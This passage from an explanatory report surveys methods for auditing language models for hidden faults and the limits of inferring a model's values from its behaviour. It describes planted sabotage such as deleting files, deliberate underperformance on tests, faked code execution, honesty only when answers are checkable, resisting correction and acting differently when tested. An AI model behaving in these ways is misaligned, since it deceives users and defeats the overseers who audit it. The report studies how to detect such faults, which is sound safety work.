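The same feature tool did help in some cases. On one document-trained model hostile to AI regulation, it raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, because features about government and regulation led the agent to ask about policy. But two of the batch tools, which need no access to the model's internals, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

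### Training as a way to audit

An auditor can also train a suspect model a little more and watch what happens. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model should pick up a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. They train the model on open examples of the suspected behaviour but let only a small random share of the available parameters change. They then calculate:

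recovered share = behaviour score after training some parameters / behaviour score after training all of them

The researchers built five pairs of models in which one had a hidden fault and the other did not. Ten kinds of trick prompt failed to distinguish the two models in a pair, but this training succeeded, usually with 3 to 10 per cent of the parameters. It also worked on an unplanted fault in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. Only a large automated search had found prompts that trigger this fault. With 5 per cent of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for pretending to run code, and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the search had never found.

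The third party could try this on Models A and B. If it suspected that one of them would resist correction, it could train both on the same examples of resistance and see which learned faster. However, the method only helps an auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. A model may also learn quickly because it is familiar with the subject. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from an unaltered one using examples that were related to the planted behaviour but did not show it. Model A was trained on many stories about AI systems that face correction, so it might learn to imitate resistance quickly without having any tendency to resist.

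Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, get a suspect model to describe its own habits without training that model. They made about 600 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and trained one small add-on that causes any of them to state its behaviour when asked. They then attached the add-on to models that had not been used to train it. An AuditBench investigator with this tool succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but the best batch tool scores 58.0 per cent in AuditBench's current results, so the lead is about one point.

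On the rebuilt version of Marks and colleagues' model, the add-on elicited admissions of 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. It never elicited the objective behind them. A list of the admitted biases would still be useful to a builder, but correcting those 16 would leave their cause in place.

The add-on also makes models report faults they do not have, often ones from the add-on's own training set. In an earlier auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute, ten detection methods failed to reliably identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. With the add-on attached, two of these models reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of replies, compared with 16 per cent for misaligned models without that fault. The difference is a useful signal, but a single report is very weak evidence that a model has the fault.

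Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (*WaXup*, 2026) found that an earlier form of the method soon memorised its training models. They created extra training models by averaging the weights of existing pairs, which raised the rate of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. Both groups' add-ons work only on models fine-tuned from the same base the add-ons were trained on. If the teams behind Models A and B had chosen an unusual base, the third party would first have to build hundreds of variants of it.

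### Including healthy models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, and the investigator always makes ten guesses. A successful run can therefore contain nine wrong accusations, and the benchmark has no healthy models on which to count false alarms. Their frequency determines what an alarm means. If a share p of models have a fault, an audit detects a share d of the faulty ones and wrongly accuses a share f of the healthy ones, then:

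probability that an accused model has a fault = d × p / [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose one model in ten has a fault and the audit detects 58 per cent of the faulty models. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of fault-free models, a flagged model has a 56 per cent chance of being faulty. If it wrongly flags 30 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent.

Passing the audit is also weaker evidence that a model has no fault than it looks. With the 5 per cent false alarm rate, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the audit detects only 22 per cent of faults, the average across AuditBench's tools on its hardest group of models, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent.

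In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of Anthropic's own auditing procedure on models with and without planted faults. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files, and added two versions without that training. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a researcher had two hours to decide which of the five had been trained to sabotage.

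He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for each of the two healthy models. Random guessing would get all five right only about 3 per cent of the time. But with only two healthy models, this result cannot show that false alarms are rare. An audit that wrongly flagged three-quarters of healthy models would still clear both of them 6 per cent of the time.

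The automated part of the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. Petri also found clear cases of sabotage by the other two, and its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded them. But these cases were missing from the overall report and the average scores, because all five models also misbehaved in many vaguer ways. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A third party that compared Models A and B by their average audit scores could miss the same kind of evidence.

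This was an easy case because the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did. In one conversation, a model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

### From a discovered fault to a ranking

The third party's task differs from these exercises in several ways, most of which make it harder. The auditors in the games knew that something might be wrong. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used AuditBench's investigator to look for hidden preferences, and also told it the type of fault, though not the subject. An auditor of Model A would not know whether there was one fault, several or none, and would have to decide when to stop looking.

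Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models learned each behaviour from concentrated training, which may make it easier to find than a fault that arose gradually from a large mixture of data. A natural fault could instead be easier to find, since nobody would have trained the model to conceal it. Anthropic's auditing agents found unexpected behaviour in Claude 4 models, and Kane and colleagues' method detected two behaviours that nobody had planted. But nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so nobody can calculate what share the auditors found.

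A confirmed fault in Model A does not show that Model A is worse than Model B. The fault may be trivial, such as excessive cheerfulness, or Model B may have a worse one that the audit missed. How each fault arose can also bias the comparison. Suppose each model has one equally serious fault, which Model A learned from documents and Model B learned from example conversations. If the audit detects faults at the rates of AuditBench's best tool, about 85 per cent for Model A's kind and 31 per cent for Model B's, it will find only Model A's fault 58 per cent of the time and only Model B's 5 per cent of the time. Even if the audit treated both models identically, it would be about twelve times as likely to make only Model A look bad as to make only Model B look bad.

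The third party can check for this bias by running its own auditing game:

1. Make several copies of Models A and B and plant the same set of faults in both, some through documents and some through conversations.
2. Mix these copies with the originals, remove the names and give them all to auditors who do not know how many have planted faults.
3. Compare how often the auditors find each planted fault in the copies of Model A and in the copies of Model B.

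If the auditors find 80 per cent of the planted faults in copies of one model and 40 per cent in copies of the other, a longer list of faults for the first model may only mean that it is easier to audit. The originals cannot serve as healthy models in this game, because a fault reported in one of them might be real. The auditors would have to check each such report by testing the behaviour directly, then judge how serious the fault is by one of the standards the third party chose at the start.

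## Mathematical results on inferring values from behaviour

Suppose the third party has narrowed its view of Model A down to two explanations. Either the model is always honest, or it is honest only when someone can check its answer. The third party asks 500 factual questions, checks every answer and finds no lies. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds between the two explanations:

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(results if always honest) / P(results if honest only when checkable)

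The third party could check every question, so both explanations give 500 honest answers a probability of 1. If the odds were 9 to 1 in favour of the always-honest explanation before the test, they are therefore still 9 to 1 afterwards. Asking five million more questions of the same kind would reduce sampling error but would not change the odds.

Only a question for which the explanations predict different answers can change the odds. The third party could secretly record what the model does during a task, then ask it what it did. If a conditionally honest model would lie in half of such cases, ten honest answers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which turns 9 to 1 into more than 9,000 to 1. But if the model suspects that anyone can check its answers, these questions are no more informative than the first 500.

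Without such questions, the conclusion depends on the starting odds that the model is always honest, and so on what the third party knows about its training. If the judges behind Model A's public preference dataset couldn't check many answers and chose the more confident reply, they rewarded honesty only where it was checkable, and even odds might be reasonable. If the second team rewarded Model B for honest answers to questions that only looked uncheckable, 9 to 1 might be fair. After identical perfect scores, the third party should then put the chance that the model is always honest at 50 per cent for Model A and 90 per cent for Model B. The cheese experiment was a laboratory example of this problem, in which one set of example conversations fitted two values.

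*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves the general result that if two hypotheses about a model's values assign the same probability to everything a tester can observe, no way of scoring the observations can distinguish them. The proof assumes that the test is finite, that the tester sees only the model's outputs, and that the model can detect some sign of testing and act on it. The paper does not show that any particular model behaves this way. Tests can still find failures and bound how often they occur under the tested conditions.

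### Many values fit the same behaviour

Working out an agent's goals from its behaviour is a standard problem in robotics, called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers represent the goals as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward of zero for every outcome, which fits any behaviour because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

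Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither does adding a bonus for an intermediate step if the same amount is always subtracted later. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains uncertain about the reward even with unlimited data of several kinds. They found that the ambiguity usually doesn't matter if the only aim is to choose the best actions in the same environment.

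It can matter a great deal when the environment changes. In this invented example, an honest reply earns 0, and the two agents differ in how they value a lie:

| Agent | Reward if caught | Reward if not caught | Average when testers catch 50% of lies | Average when users catch 10% of lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes lying | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dislikes being caught | −5 | +3 | −1 | +2.2 |

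During testing, a lie is worth −1 on average to both agents, so both tell the truth. In use, the second agent lies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data show only the average reward of each action, and the chances of the outcomes then change, the data place no limit on the average reward of the affected actions. The result assumes that rewards depend on outcomes, as they do here. Testing in several environments helps, so the third party should include tests in which the model has reason to think that people rarely catch lies.

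Preference comparisons leave less ambiguity about values than most other data, partly because judges are inconsistent. Suppose one judge values an honest reply at 3, an evasive one at 2 and a harmful one at 0, and another judge differs only in valuing the evasive reply at 1. If they never made mistakes, both would always choose the honest reply over the evasive one, and their choices would show only the order. If they follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first chooses the honest reply 73 per cent of the time and the second 88 per cent, which shows the size of the gap. The size of the gap matters for risky decisions. A method with an even chance of producing an honest or a harmful reply is worth 1.5 on average to both judges, so the first would prefer a certain evasive reply and the second would prefer the method.

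This depends on people making mistakes in exactly the way the formula assumes. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications.

### Telling values from mistakes

Inferring an agent's goals is even harder when the observer does not know how well the agent pursues them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models an agent as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. The paper is about human preferences, but the mathematics also applies to a language model.

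Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 97 right. At least four combinations of values and planner fit:

| What the model values | How it chooses its answers |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | It tries to pick the answer it values most, but its reasoning fails three times |
| Wrong answers | It tries to pick the answer it values least, and its reasoning fails on the same three questions |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule that produces these 100 answers |
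| Giving exactly these 100 answers | It picks the answer it values most, without error |

Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, the second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because they differ only by two minus signs, one on the values and one on the planner. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to choose the first over the second, even though the second seems absurd and most people would reject it in favour of a simpler one. The last two are among the simplest explanations of all, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. They also assume that the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation cannot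 help.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the empty ones. An account of human values and biases would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple formula for it.

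One objection to this part of the argument is that a sensible explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. Another is that the argument would seem to show that physicists cannot use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, since a "law" could list everything that happens. These objections do not affect the result about the two minus signs, which is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot distinguish a set of values from its opposite.

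The explanations all predict the same answers from the current model, so the difference between them has no practical effect until someone improves the model. If an upgraded model always chose what it values most, the first explanation would predict 100 correct answers and the second would predict none.

Observers therefore have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational or which values are likely. One is that an agent usually does better than chance at getting what it values, which would rule out the second explanation. People make assumptions like this about each other all the time. For a custom model, knowing that training rewarded correct answers is a good reason to treat the three wrong ones as mistakes, but the same training could also have produced a model that values correct answers only when someone can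 check them.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a very simple example, that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program takes a number n and returns n + 1. If alignment is a property of a program's outputs, the theorem also implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it is aligned.

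Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain why with an argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone has a checker that examines any program and always reports correctly whether it is aligned.
2. Write a new program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the new program's own code. (A program can be written to reproduce its own code.)
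3. If the checker reports "aligned", the new program gives a harmful answer. If it reports "misaligned", the new program gives only harmless ones.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, someone may still be able to settle the question for a particular one. A builder needs to verify only one model and can design it to be easy to verify.

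Melo and colleagues make this point themselves, and gave the published version of their paper the more optimistic title *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and a limit on the length of its replies guarantees that it stops. It also accepts only a finite number of prompts, so in principle someone could run all of them and check each reply. In practice there are far too many to check. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

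Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding design, in which a second program, the judge, examines every reply before the user sees it and replaces any it rejects with a safe standard reply. The combined system then satisfies the judge however badly the model behaves. They accept that the main practical difficulty is writing a judge that captures the intended values. The guarantee can also fail when the model works as an agent in a loop, because the judge checks replies one at a time and a series of acceptable steps can add up to something harmful. The loop might never stop unless the builder limits the number of steps.

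Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, but argues that this is not enough for an AI that rewrites itself. The paper applies Rice's theorem to the changes instead of the system, and proves that no general method can tell from a system's present certificate whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. That seems too strong, since the theorem again concerns a method for all systems and does not rule out a proof about one particular update. But the practical warning is sound, because even a perfect certificate for Model A would not cover the version its team releases after more fine-tuning.

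Rice's theorem is a smaller obstacle for the third party than the number of possible prompts and the difficulty of writing down the right values. A result from cryptography is more troubling for testers, because under standard assumptions someone can plant certain behaviours in a model and no efficient test will find them.

### Short tests that are enough

Finding out whether an agent shares the tester's values can be much easier than working out exactly what it values. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the shortest test that would determine this. They count an agent as exactly aligned if every action it takes is among the best available according to the tester's reward function.

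Their main result rests on two assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it always chooses an action that is best by some reward function of its own. Its reward must also be a weighted sum of features that the tester knows, such as the number of water squares on a route. The tester can then ask which of two routes the robot prefers. Each answer puts a condition on the robot's weights, w:

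w · (features of the preferred route − features of the rejected route) > 0

The preferred route must have the higher weighted total. A good set of questions leaves only weights that would make the robot act as the tester wants.

In one example, a robot crosses an island on a grid. The tester's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to test the robot. The first checks whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more ordinary squares, and the second whether it prefers ordinary squares to water. Any robot that meets the assumptions and answers both correctly will act well everywhere on that map.

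Brown and colleagues also tried the idea in a driving simulation where they had to infer the tester's values from choices between routes. With a simulated tester, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot, a test based on real people's choices was right 72 per cent of the time.

They prove that two tests can be enough for an unlimited number of environments that share the same situations and reward function, provided the tester can build any test environment and see everything the robot would do in it. If the tester can only watch individual actions, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same situation.

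Large language models break these assumptions in several ways:

- A rational agent's preferences do not depend on the wording of a question, but language models' answers can.
- Nobody has a list of features that captures what a language model responds to. Brown and colleagues note that a neural network could learn the features, but the tester would still need to know that they included the ones that matter.
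- The test relies on the agent's stated preferences matching its actions, which was not always true of Claude Mythos 5.
- A map has a fixed set of squares, while users can type almost anything.

The short tests therefore offer no guarantee for Models A and B. The method of choosing questions is still useful, since each question should rule out a set of values that the earlier ones left open.

### Measuring the ambiguity that remains

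Another approach is to accept that several reward functions will fit the same behaviour and report how much they differ. *IR³* (2026) reports that auditors have seldom used inverse reinforcement learning on finished language models, and *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that existing attempts inherit the method's ambiguity. The reward implied by a DPO-tuned model's probabilities does not resolve this ambiguity, because it mostly shows which replies the tuning made more likely.

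Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayes' rule to calculate a probability distribution over possible rewards. They tested the method on six small models, with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters. They first used reinforcement learning to make each model's writing less toxic, with scores from a toxicity classifier as the reward. Because they had chosen this reward, they could check whether the audit recovered it.

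The audit compares short continuations of the same prompt from before and after this training. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, and that the trained model's reply beats the original's with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Each weight starts with a wide distribution centred on zero. The audit then adds the data in five rounds, each starting from the distribution that the previous round produced.

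In the Llama model with about a billion parameters, the spread shrank with every round, and the inferred reward became better at distinguishing the two models' replies. Bou and colleagues then retrained the original model with the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to score well by writing repetitive text that drifted off topic or ended abruptly. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the true reward, and the text stayed fluent. The remaining ambiguity was therefore small enough for retraining. The method also became less certain about text unlike its training data, so an auditor could see where not to rely on the inferred reward.

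This is a much easier problem than auditing Model A, because the researchers looked for one known goal and toxicity is visible in the text itself. They acknowledge that a weighted sum may be too simple for complex behaviour and that the result depends on the quality of the features. A narrow distribution shows only that few rewards *of the assumed kind* fit the data. In this version, the reward depends only on the reply, not the prompt, so it cannot represent a rule such as "be honest only when the question is checkable". An auditor could therefore become very confident about a conditionally honest model without ever considering the right explanation.

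The third party could extend the method by adding features that describe both the question and the reply, including whether a lie would be easy to catch. It would also need versions of each model from before and after tuning. If the data contained only checkable questions, the weight for lies that nobody could catch would stay as uncertain as it was at the start, so the third party would know to ask uncheckable questions next.
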